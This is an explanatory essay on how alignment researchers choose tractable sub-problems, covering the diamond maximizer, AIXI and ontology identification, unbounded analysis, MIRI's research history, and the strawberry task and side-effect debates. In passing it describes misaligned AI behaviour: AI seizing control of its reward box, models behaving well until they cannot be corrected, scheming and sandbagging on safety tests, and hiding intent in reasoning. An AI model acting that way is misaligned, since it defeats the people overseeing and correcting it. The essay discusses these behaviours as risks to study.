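# Criteria for Judging Which Alignment Sub-Problems Are Worth Pursuing

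## Why alignment is studied through easier problems

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. The term covers both chatbots that make up facts and hypothetical machines far more capable than any person. Researchers can't yet experiment on machines that capable, so they study easier problems and argue that the answers will carry over.

Alignment research borrows some concepts from economics and computer science. A utility function U assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each available action *a* by multiplying the probability of each outcome *o* given that action by the outcome's utility, then adding up the results, P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), over all outcomes. It chooses the action with the highest total. Much of the older theory models a powerful AI this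 way and looks for a U that would be safe to give it.

Engineers build today's systems by training a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, rather than by writing a utility function. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, then adjust it further, often by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers.

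Reward is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. A video site may want satisfied viewers but train its recommender on clicks, and the recommender can then do very well on clicks while feeding addiction or polarisation. Researchers call this mismatch between intention and scoring rule the outer alignment problem. The inner alignment problem is a mismatch between the scoring rule and the system's eventual goal. A network that earned high reward in training need not pursue reward afterwards, because training only strengthens whatever internal processes happened to score well.

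### The claim that human values are complex

*Complexity of value*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, gives the usual reason for doubting that alignment can be solved by writing down the right goal. The argument concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. If an AI had to be complete when its builders finished it and could learn nothing more by looking at humans, its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data, and any goal short enough to state in a few lines would turn out badly.

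The article bases this on several claims. Values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake includes life, health, truth, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. No clever principle compresses the list, just as most long strings of data have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Value is also fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might deliver none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it, perhaps because the missing bytes required somebody conscious to be there to enjoy the result.

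The compression argument is the weakest of these, since human values are not a string drawn at random. Fragility is the most disputed. In the standard illustrations, a person writes a definition by hand and forgets something very important, but critics doubt that a machine that learned from examples would make that kind of mistake. A network trained on photographs of faces, for example, rarely leaves out the nostrils, as someone describing a face in words might. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats the related fear that strange, inhuman drives in trained systems will end in catastrophe as real, but less worrying than the best-known pessimists believe, especially for AIs of intermediate capability. A commenter on the Arbital article questions whether complexity matters much in practice, arguing that even if all humans were certain they wanted only diamonds, they would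 still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish.

If the thesis holds, evidence of a system's good moral conduct is harder to generalize from. Factual reasoning has a simple core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the data, so a system that answers some factual questions well tends to answer others well. If values have no similar core, a system's good conduct on some moral problems is weak evidence that it will act well on others.

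### No direct test

Engineers usually find out whether a solution works by trying it, but alignment researchers cannot yet do this with the systems that worry them most. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *Position* that people who want to prevent an AI takeover do not yet have generally superhuman systems to align. When they do, a failed trial may be the last one, because an AI capable enough to be worth testing might also be able to stop people from correcting it. Even a successful trial would be hard to interpret, because a system whose goals conflict with human goals has an incentive to behave well until people can no longer interfere.

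So researchers work on *sub-problems*, which are parts or simplified versions of the alignment problem that they can study separately. A *proxy problem* is an easier problem that they study in the hope that its solution will help with the harder one. (A proxy objective, by contrast, is a quantity that an AI is trained to optimize.) *Transfer* occurs when a solution or insight from the proxy problem carries over to the real one.

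Aircraft designers also use stand-ins, but they know from fluid mechanics which quantities must match for a wind-tunnel result to apply to a full-sized wing. Alignment researchers have no such list, so each result on an easier problem needs its own argument that it carries over to the harder one. Disputes over whether a sub-problem is worth pursuing are very often disputes over that argument.

If a proxy problem is a special case of alignment, then a proof that it can't be solved also proves that the general problem can't be solved. A solution to the proxy may not carry over, because the simplification may have removed the hard part. A long run of failed attempts on the proxy doesn't prove that either problem is unsolvable.

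### What splitting a problem saves

Suppose a design for a safe AI involves three choices, each with ten options, of which one is right. If researchers can test each choice separately, they need at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 trials. If they can only test the whole design, they may need as many as 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

The work saved by solving a problem in parts grows fast with the problem's size. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind search takes, on average, fifty billion billion trials, half of the 100¹⁰ possible combinations. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the search takes about 50 trials per dial, or 500 in all.

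Even in a safe whose dials do not click, the right setting of one dial does not depend on the others, but the burglar cannot tell when he has found it. Splitting a problem therefore helps only if the parts are nearly independent and there is some sign that one part is right while the rest are still wrong. A good proxy problem provides such a sign, which is why some researchers prefer "crisp" tasks that a program can score to "fuzzy" ones that need judgement.

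More trials are needed when the choices interact. If the best option for the second choice depends on the first, while the third stays separate, a researcher has to test the first two together, and the count rises to 10 × 10 + 10 = 110. If all three interact, it is back at 1,000. A researcher who doesn't know about the interaction is even worse off, because he will run 30 trials, pick the three winners and combine them in a design where they don't work together.

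Many real systems fall between these extremes. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact weakly, and gave the example of a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside them. After several hours each room settles at its own temperature, almost regardless of its neighbours, but after several days the whole building is at one temperature. Two parts of alignment could likewise look independent in a short experiment and prove to be linked in a longer one. Researchers also can't make parts independent just by declaring them so, because, as *My decomposition of the alignment problem* points out, which parts can vary without disturbing the others depends on the problem itself.

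### Two ways to divide alignment

One division is to define the behaviour that people want and then build a system that produces it. This suits the mathematics of expected utility, since the first task is to find U and the second to maximise it. But the halves interact. A slightly wrong definition may do no harm in a weak optimiser and a great deal in a strong one, which searches out the cases where definition and intention come apart. (Goodhart's law is the general name for this.)

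Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticises a similar plan, in which developers capture what they want in a scoring rule, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that score. Turner objects that an AI which cares about evaluations of how many diamonds a plan will yield does not care about diamonds themselves. Such an AI can benefit from exploiting any error in the evaluator, and he is 95 per cent confident that such evaluators will have exploitable errors. The first half of the plan therefore requires an evaluator that a superhuman optimiser cannot fool, which he thinks is harder to achieve than alignment as a whole.

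Nobody knows a scoring rule that would hold up under this treatment even for diamonds, so Turner infers that the complexity of human values is not the bottleneck. The failure could mean that alignment is hard or that this is a bad way to divide the problem, and he leans toward the second explanation. He would use reward to shape the system's motives directly, in which case the reward need not resemble the motives it produces. This approach doesn't need a perfect evaluator, but it does require predicting which motives a given course of training will produce, and nobody can do that reliably either.

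The rival division separates motivation from competence by first getting the AI to try to help, then making it good at helping. People often sincerely try to help one another, but nobody can write down the best possible behaviour for someone else's goals. Mistakes should also do less harm, since a well-meaning but clumsy assistant can ask questions and accept correction. It might still do something terrible by accident, such as building a successor that is not well-meaning.

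However, "trying" has no definition as precise as the one for expected utility. Separating it from competence also makes some pressing problems look as if they can wait, because they fall under competence. A well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their judgement matures, invent pastimes they cannot resist, or come up with persuasive arguments for false moral conclusions. Defenders answer that such an AI would see the need to learn what people value first, and would avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. But what counts as irreversible depends on values. Someone who believes that space colonisation would multiply suffering could regard any resources not spent on stopping it as an irreversible loss. This seems awkward for a two-part plan, because the AI needs some grasp of human values before it can be cautious.

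*The alignment problems* proposes dividing alignment into a low-stakes problem, in which no single mistake is disastrous, and a high-stakes problem, in which one may be. Each part allows assumptions that the full problem does not, and solving both would give researchers an idea of how to combine the solutions.

### Ways to make the problem easier

Adding assumptions in this way is a form of *relaxation*, which means making a problem easier by removing or weakening some of its constraints. Several relaxations are common, and researchers often combine them.

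- A simpler goal. Something that takes one line to state replaces human values, as in the diamond maximizer, an imaginary AI that makes as much diamond as it can.
- Unlimited computing power. The aim is then an *unbounded solution*, a fully specified program that would solve the problem if computation cost nothing. If nobody can write even that, faster hardware is not what is missing.
- A weaker system. Existing language models stand in for superhuman ones. This makes experiments possible, and leaves open whether the later systems will fail in the same way.
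- A known toy world. Researchers write every rule of a small simulated environment, so they know the true state of affairs and can check whether the system did what they intended.

How much of the alignment problem an easier version can leave out depends on what counts as success. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects the standard of building AIs that people would happily give almost arbitrary power. One of its goals is to avoid a takeover by misaligned systems. Under that lower standard, an easier version can leave out more and still be useful.

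### Content and formation

Whether a proxy problem must involve human values is two questions, one for each part of what "human values" covers. *Value content* is which outcomes people care about and how much. *Value formation* is how a brain comes to have its values and to attach them to things in the world. Frankena's list is about content. A psychologist studying formation could ask how a child who has met three dogs comes to care about dogs in general, without taking any view on how much dogs matter.

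The complexity thesis is about the content of human values, and a fairly simple process can produce complicated content. Arbital allows that a short program might in principle pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories, but this would take an absurd amount of computing and an unacceptable loss of simulated lives. Turner focuses instead on how values form. Humans are the only known generally intelligent minds with human-compatible values, and on his account they did not acquire them by adopting a scoring rule. That account is a hypothesis about the brain, but it gives a reason to study how values form, even for someone who has given up on writing their content down. Other work tries to avoid both specifying values and studying their formation. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* calls a consideration value-free if agents with very different values would share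 it, and gives avoiding side effects as an example.

Language models have changed the argument over content. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addresses the debate over whether leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, should now consider alignment easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 follows directions and respects moral constraints fairly well. Barnett says he is not claiming that MIRI expected AIs to fail to understand human values. An AI can have a concept without pursuing it. *Pointing* is the further step of making the AI's goal refer to the chosen concept, and a model's good answers to ethical questions do not show that anyone has achieved this.

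### Different ideals under one name

Researchers also disagree about which harder problem the easier ones should be versions of. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha and colleagues distinguish uses of "alignment" by what is being aligned and to what, and find three ideals. Task reliability means that a system's measurable behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Social judiciousness means that deployed systems, together with their social setting, meet some outside moral standard. Takeover avoidance concerns what a future superintelligent system would optimise for.

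Progress on one sub-problem can set back another. Reducing hallucinations (confident false statements) improves social judiciousness because the model spreads less misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, and a researcher worried about takeover may object unless it comes with specific countermeasures. A misaligned model that better understands its situation could scheme more effectively or deliberately underperform on safety tests. Similarly, training a model's written reasoning to look inoffensive may make the text more agreeable while teaching the model to hide its intent.

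Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They reply that shared projects exist, such as filtering training data, but that a claim of broad harmony would need positive evidence. Their own argument is also conceptual. They list how often reducing hallucination measurably increases the capabilities that scheming requires as an open research question, so the paper makes conflict plausible without showing how common or how large it is.

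Their advice on experiments does not depend on that number. They want researchers to distinguish an ideal from the "alignment proxies" measured in existing models. One such proxy is preference alignment, which counts a system as aligned if it has preference-like states and those preferences are desirable by some stated standard. Naming the proxy lets a critic dispute whether a language model has preferences at all without first settling whether an AI takeover is plausible.

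## The diamond maximizer: could it be solved with unlimited computing power?

The diamond maximizer problem simplifies alignment by assuming a simple goal and unlimited computing power. In *Diamond maximizer*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a complete description of a program that, on a computer larger than physics allows, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could.

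Yudkowsky chose diamond because it can be defined precisely in physical terms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of how many neutrons it has, and it counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state, measured along each atom's own path through spacetime. If atom *i* spends time τᵢ that way, then U = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ. For example, a thousand atoms bonded this way for ten years give the same utility as ten thousand atoms bonded for one year.

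This definition counts a few things that aren't diamond. In neopentane, a small hydrocarbon, the central carbon atom is bonded to four others, so it would count. The molecule's other four carbon atoms would not, so an agent with limited carbon scores higher by making diamond, where nearly every atom counts. Yudkowsky accepts any precise definition as long as people would recognise its highest-scoring outcomes as diamond.

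He also describes an easier, "unreflective" version. In it, the computer is outside the physical world and interacts with it only through sensors and motors, and the agent never has to deal with other agents that can predict its choices.

| Difficulty | Full version | Unreflective version |
|---|---|---|
| Describing complicated human values | absent | absent |
| Finding a method fast enough for real computers | absent | absent |
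| Understanding that an anvil dropped on the computer would end its work | present | absent |
| Keeping the same goal while rewriting its own code | present | absent |
| Dealing with other agents that can predict it | present | absent |
| Uncertainty about mathematical facts it hasn't yet worked out | present | absent |
| Finding diamond in a learned model of the world | present | present |

Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of finding diamond in a learned model *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a model of the world contains. He thinks it is plausibly the main difficulty left in the unreflective version. If even that version is very hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason alignment is hard.

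### An agent that maximises reward

The best-known design for an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It starts with no knowledge of its world, so it treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. It keeps the programs that, given its past actions, output exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far. Shorter programs get more weight. A program *p* of ℓ(*p*) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so a 100-bit program has eight times the weight of a 103-bit one.

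A plan π specifies what to do after each possible observation. AIXI scores each plan by adding up, over all surviving programs,

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) × R_p(π),

where R_p(π) is the total reward that program *p* predicts under the plan, up to some time limit. It follows the plan with the highest score. No computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check. A variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*, so an absurdly large but finite computer would be enough.

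Nobody knows how to compute D_p(π), the amount of diamond in the world that program *p* describes, so replacing R_p(π) with D_p(π) is not enough to get a diamond maximizer. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that people know what a program's output means, because it has to match the data from the agent's webcam, but not what anything inside the program means. A program that predicts well may contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in it. In an extreme case, the program might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation has chosen to predict webcam data, and any diamond in our world would appear only somewhere in that civilisation's thoughts.

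Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because the easiest way to get such pictures is to take control of the webcam. Other rewards have the same problem. In 2015, MIRI gave the example of a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program like AIXI will become very good at answering if nothing can damage the box, but if the box can be opened, the best plan is probably to open it and make it always give the top score.

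### When the physics changes

One response is to allow only hypotheses in which diamond is easy to identify. The Arbital article describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Every atom is a record in memory with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. D_p is now the number of type-6 records whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 records. The programmers also supply a rule for translating simulated light into webcam data. The agent weighs these universes by simplicity and how well they fit the data, then follows the plan with the highest expected amount of diamond.

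The real universe is quantum-mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. Once the agent has seen the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing a giant computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe that contains this computer, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do in our universe.

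In effect, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms. It gives zero probability to universes where carbon has parts. An agent that considered those universes possible but gave them all the same utility would act the same way, because in both cases they don't affect its choice of action.

A person who valued diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*, and the article has no candidate formula for it, even for a computer of unlimited size. Peter de Blanc had described the general difficulty in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent whose utility function refers to objects in its old model can't evaluate anything in a new model until it translates the function. De Blanc noted that defining utility over the agent's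 sensory inputs avoids the problem, since those don't change with the model, but the designers care about the outside world.

Writing today's physics into the agent would fix this particular failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A realistic agent would also run into trouble long before it discovered new physics, because it would think in terms of wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

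Several proposals have the agent search its learned model for things that fit a description. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard suggested defining utility by specifications that match objects in whatever model the agent learns. The Arbital article adds that the hypotheses would have to use a language that people can read, with objects, categories and causes. A program could then look for carbon as a kind of thing that bonds to four others like itself, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. Alternatively, it could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If several things fit, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its model, which is the original problem again.

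Rebinding can also reintroduce questions of value. Someone who knows nothing of neutrons can't say whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, should count. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but only because he knew to mention neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. Almost any answer will do for diamond, but the answers for human values are part of what people care about, so a method that works for diamonds might leave many of those questions undecided.

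A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the example creates its own difficulty. The diamond goal is so simple that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and specify which part of it is diamond, an approach that looks unworkable even for diamonds. The commenter thinks that whatever process taught the agent what a "programmer" is would also update that idea when the physics changed. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but considers this a very strange way to describe it. The objection works well against AIXI-atomic but less well against the general problem, because updating a concept of diamond is not the same as giving the agent a goal that refers to it.

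### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

The standard behind the diamond problem is that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what solving it involves. Yudkowsky calls research based on this standard *unbounded analysis*, and the article of that title explains it through the history of chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He argued, correctly, that a man was hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that in chess no move follows necessarily from any other, and the opponent is free to do as he likes.

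In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess on a large enough computer. It lists every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on until each line of play ends. The tree is finite because the game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. Because the tree includes every legal reply, the program can handle an opponent who is free to choose any move, which Poe thought no machine could do.

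The tree is far too big for any real computer to search, so Shannon went on to suggest shortcuts such as searching only part of it and counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, and programmers needed several new ideas to get there. One of them, alpha-beta pruning, lets a program skip branches that can't affect its choice. An unbounded solution can therefore come decades before a practical one, but a faster computer wouldn't have solved Poe's difficulty.

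Requiring a full specification also makes vague ideas easier to detect. Someone could write a formal-looking paper about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move without saying how to calculate it, but they would get stuck on that step if they tried to write the program. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice this at a whiteboard, without writing the code. A complete specification also settles arguments. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward, nobody could reply that the specification meant something else.

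MIRI used the standard to choose problems. Its researchers asked what they still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler. From those problems, they kept the ones that could already be studied mathematically, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to cover, and that people would have to solve before they could safely hand the rest to machines.

### How an unbounded solution can miss the point

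Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. One such mistake is to simplify away the confusing part of a problem. Yudkowsky's example comes from research on *tiling agents*, which asks when an agent that can build a successor or rewrite itself will pass on its goals. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes this as a problem of trust, because the agent has to rely on something at least as intelligent as itself whose behaviour it can't predict in detail.

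An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate exactly what each possible successor would do and what would follow, then build the one with the best results, but only if the agent were larger than any successor it simulated. Each successor would in turn have to be larger than its own successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Exact simulation also removes the need for trust, so it doesn't explain how an agent could trust its successor.

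Yudkowsky advises stating exactly what was missing and making it a new requirement. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions. Researchers then imagined agents that reason by formal proof. Ideally, such an agent would prove that whatever its successor proves to be safe is safe. But results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, so in the simplest designs each successor must use a weaker logic than its parent. Successors again become weaker, but this time the assumption of perfect simulation isn't the cause. The problem might be peculiar to agents that reason by proof, but Yudkowsky asks anyone who thinks so to demonstrate that probabilistic reasoning avoids it.

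Another mistake is to hide the confusing part in an undefined term. AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can affect its computer. A researcher who wants to drop that assumption could add a term to the agent's calculation for the expected utility of everything that might change or destroy its hardware. If he can't say how to compute the term, the agent is no longer a program. Yudkowsky's warning sign for both mistakes is that the paper was very easy to write.

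These checks depend on judgement. Yudkowsky rejects the exact simulation partly because he feels it explains nothing, and another researcher might feel differently. The requirement that a solution not force successors to be weaker is easier to check.

### How far the standard holds

If no unbounded solution exists, no practical one does either. But Yudkowsky's standard is about what people know how to write, and people often make things they can't specify. Evolution produced animals that pursue objects in the outside world without anyone first writing down an ideal version. A developer might likewise train a network that makes diamonds and be unable to say how it does so.

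MIRI would reply that a system like that may pass its tests and then fail under new conditions. Its example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One resulting circuit used its own tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It would have stopped working in an empty room, and tests on a simulated circuit board that left out radio waves would not have shown why. This is a good argument for understanding a system before trusting it, but it doesn't show that nobody can build the system without that understanding.

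The chess story is also only one case. Shannon had an ideal program before anyone had a good one, but gamblers and insurers calculated with probabilities for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern foundations in 1933. MIRI cites Kolmogorov as a success for its approach, and his work led to useful tools, but practical work didn't have to wait for him.

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2020) argues for assuming unlimited computation because computing power and data are growing quickly, a reason that doesn't depend on claims about confusion. If both are plentiful, the parts of alignment that deserve attention are those that stay hard however much computation and data are available. Similarly, someone planning a drive across America in a petrol car doesn't begin with the filling stations, because they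 are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car might well begin with the charging points. Donald Hobson replied that he cares instead about which parts people can solve without solving the rest. He also expects good practical algorithms to approach some neat ideal as computing power grows, and the ideal is often easier to find.

John Maxwell objected that some failures appear only with unlimited computation, so a problem that looks hard in that setting may never affect a real system. Wentworth agreed that the failure of one algorithm that uses unlimited computation proves little. Removing a limit can't make a problem harder, because any solution to the original problem is still a solution. A problem is a good candidate for a hard one only if no known method solves it even with unlimited computation. AIXI-atomic's failure is therefore weak evidence on its own. The case for ontology identification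 as a hard problem also depends on the failure of other approaches, and few people had tried any when Yudkowsky wrote.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different doubt in a comment on Yudkowsky's original article. He thought the diamond maximizer was a good example to have, but was sceptical that it was much easier than the real goal. If he is right, the problem still shows that complicated values aren't the only obstacle, but working on it is unlikely to bring quick progress because the simplification removes little of the difficulty.

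### Heuristic reasoners and trained networks

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of MIRI's papers. One reviewer expected future AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but don't rely on proofs, and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic would be relevant to such systems. Nate Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He used logic because it was the best tool available for describing reasoning about computer programs, and he did not expect real systems to be theorem provers.

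Soares accepted another reviewer's view that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought the disagreement came down to how hard alignment would be without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Later events have gone against him on the second question, since today's leading systems are trained neural networks and theory of MIRI's sort did little to change that. It is still unknown how hard such systems will be to align at superhuman levels.

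The diamond problem only partly applies to trained networks. A network is hard to interpret, like one of AIXI's programs, but it doesn't have a fixed list of basic objects that one discovery could make useless. A language model can discuss carbon as a gemstone, as an atom or in terms of quantum mechanics, so it has something like the layered model that the Arbital article calls for. Developers still don't know how to define a system's goal in terms of that concept and preserve that connection as the system learns.

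Yudkowsky did not expect the mathematics itself to carry over. In comments that Soares included with his reply, Yudkowsky predicted that techniques for real AIs would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and said that complicated proofs mostly showed that researchers were still floundering. He thought the main benefit was stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. This makes the work useful even if no theorem ever applies to a neural network, but it also makes failure harder to define.

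### What the programme produced

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, divides the design of reliable agents into realistic world-models, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, and reasoning about smarter successors. The clearest success was on uncertainty about logical facts. MIRI's researchers had one method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that respected the logical links between them, and another that learned from patterns, such as how often a given digit appears in π. Soares thought neither was very interesting by itself. Surprisingly, the obvious ways of doing each were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to a more general theory called logical induction.

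Other results include reflective oracles (an idealised tool for agents that reason about one another) and work on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), but none of them is a program for making diamonds.

MIRI made this research its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy work in 2017. Soares wrote in 2020 that the later push had "largely failed". He was describing only the later work, though people sometimes apply his verdict to the earlier theory too. But in its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research as a whole, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and it put policy and public communication first. It closed the Agent Foundations team that year. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling extinction extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI research.

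This is mostly a judgement about time, and people close to the work disagree about the theory. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the Agent Foundations team a clear success for its time because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. A commenter on the strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which is too few to show that foundational work can't succeed.

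Demski and several other researchers in this tradition are continuing the work at Resolution, an organisation that aims to automate alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen argues that building a superintelligence safely requires a much better theory of minds. He thinks the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying its arrival. The team will try using AI to speed up its own work, though Gillen isn't sure how much that will help.

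## The strawberry task and side-effect penalties: can safety be defined without human values?

A working diamond maximizer would be a catastrophe, because people contain carbon that it could turn into diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry task also has a simple goal, but a limited one. An AI must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a particular plate without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. In the stricter version, it must then do nothing else.

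Nobody today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that did it would have to be extremely capable. In Nate Soares's view, making a strawberry and not something else would also show that the AI's designers can direct it, and stopping there would show that it is either corrigible or has a very delicate sense of what people mean by doing nothing. Its designers wouldn't have to tell it what makes a human life go well.

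Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* has a more ordinary example. A task-based AI carries out limited jobs for its users instead of running the world on its own judgement. Here the job is to paint every car pink. The AI shouldn't paint everything else pink in case some of it turns out to be a car. It shouldn't use white paint under pink lights because white is cheaper. It also shouldn't build a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the universe with more pink cars.

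Some critics doubt that "nothing else" has a clear boundary, since the atoms for the strawberries must come from somewhere and the AI would probably have to invent new technology to arrange them. Others expect much of the work to teach people about strawberry genetics and little about alignment. A more serious objection is that an AI with good values might fail the task, because about 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about them might refuse to stand by once the plate was full. The strawberry task could then be harder than the alignment people need, which is a flaw in a proxy problem.

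### Values last or values first

People who like the strawberry task often have a two-stage plan in mind. Researchers first find out how to get a powerful AI to do anything safely. They then give it human values, perhaps by telling it to work out what a group of moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought, and to act on that. The rival plan aims at human values from the start. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier co-written a proposal for low-impact AI, defended the rival plan in 2021. His argument has five steps:

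1. A superintelligent AI that nobody has confined can affect the world.
2. It can't avoid doing so. It may order materials, people will react to its existence, and tiny disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather.
3. Its designers therefore can't ask for no effects, only for no large or dangerous ones.
4. Which effects count as large or dangerous depends on what people value.
5. So an AI that reliably avoids such effects needs a good understanding of human values, including in situations unlike any in its training.

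To support the fourth step, Armstrong imagined an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, this effect is enormous, and killing every human is trivial by comparison. An AI that minimised displaced mass might therefore kill everyone to correct the orbits. People would rather let the orbits drift, but that preference depends on human values that physics doesn't supply.

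The same problem comes up in smaller decisions. If the AI makes its strawberries with a swarm of microscopic robots, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use the robots afterwards.

One commenter thought Armstrong was too quick to call people indifferent to changes in the weather, arguing that they leave it to luck because they can't control it. An AI, the commenter said, might foresee that running a fan would both knock an apple off a table and steer a hurricane, and would then have to consider the hurricane. Armstrong replied that people would still hardly mind if all the weather came six days late. The commenter's point seems to support Armstrong, though, because a more capable AI foresees more effects and so has more to weigh.

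### How much the AI has to know

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values, but he thought little followed from this. He thought any superintelligent AI will contain some information about values, and that it would be hard to keep this information out. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of it, possibly more than Shah himself. Armstrong needed the much stronger claim that designers must build in all of human values, or so much of them that they might as well add the rest.

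Shah would have the AI act like a well-motivated personal assistant. Armstrong had described an AI whose actions would decide which of two new AI designs people deployed, either of which would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah answered that the AI should describe both options to the human, explain the likely consequences and ask which they prefer. If the person's answer depends on the order of the questions, the AI can ask how they would like to be asked. If that fails, it can choose at random or take an average, and in an emergency it can make its best guess.

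Steven Byrnes made a similar case using the example of an assistant who works for a woman called Alice. If she tells him to help where he can, be very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt, he can learn to do this by watching her and asking questions. If she instead tells him to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre, the task is far harder and any mistake is far more dangerous. Armstrong wasn't persuaded, because he thought an AI that could weigh all the trade-offs involved in safely making a cup of tea would already have so much of human preferences that very little would remain to add.

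Byrnes thought Armstrong was focusing on the wrong difficulty. In his view, an AI could learn what most people find uncontroversial by watching a lot of online videos. More complicated norms would take more videos, but he thought the hard step was motivating the AI to follow the norms it had learned. He expected that step to take the same effort however complicated the norms were, though he thought matching one person's preferences exactly, oddities included, would take much more.

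An AI can represent human values without pursuing them. Turner (2022) illustrates this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* with an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI may correctly predict that people would hate this but do it anyway, because it is searching for plans that make a proof more likely, and leaving resources for people would make one less likely.

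Armstrong shows that a safe and powerful AI must contain a good deal of information about values, but language models have made this the easier half of the problem. He doesn't show that pointing an AI at human norms is a different kind of problem from pointing it at strawberries. If they are the same kind of problem, there is still a general problem to solve first, as the two-stage plan assumes.

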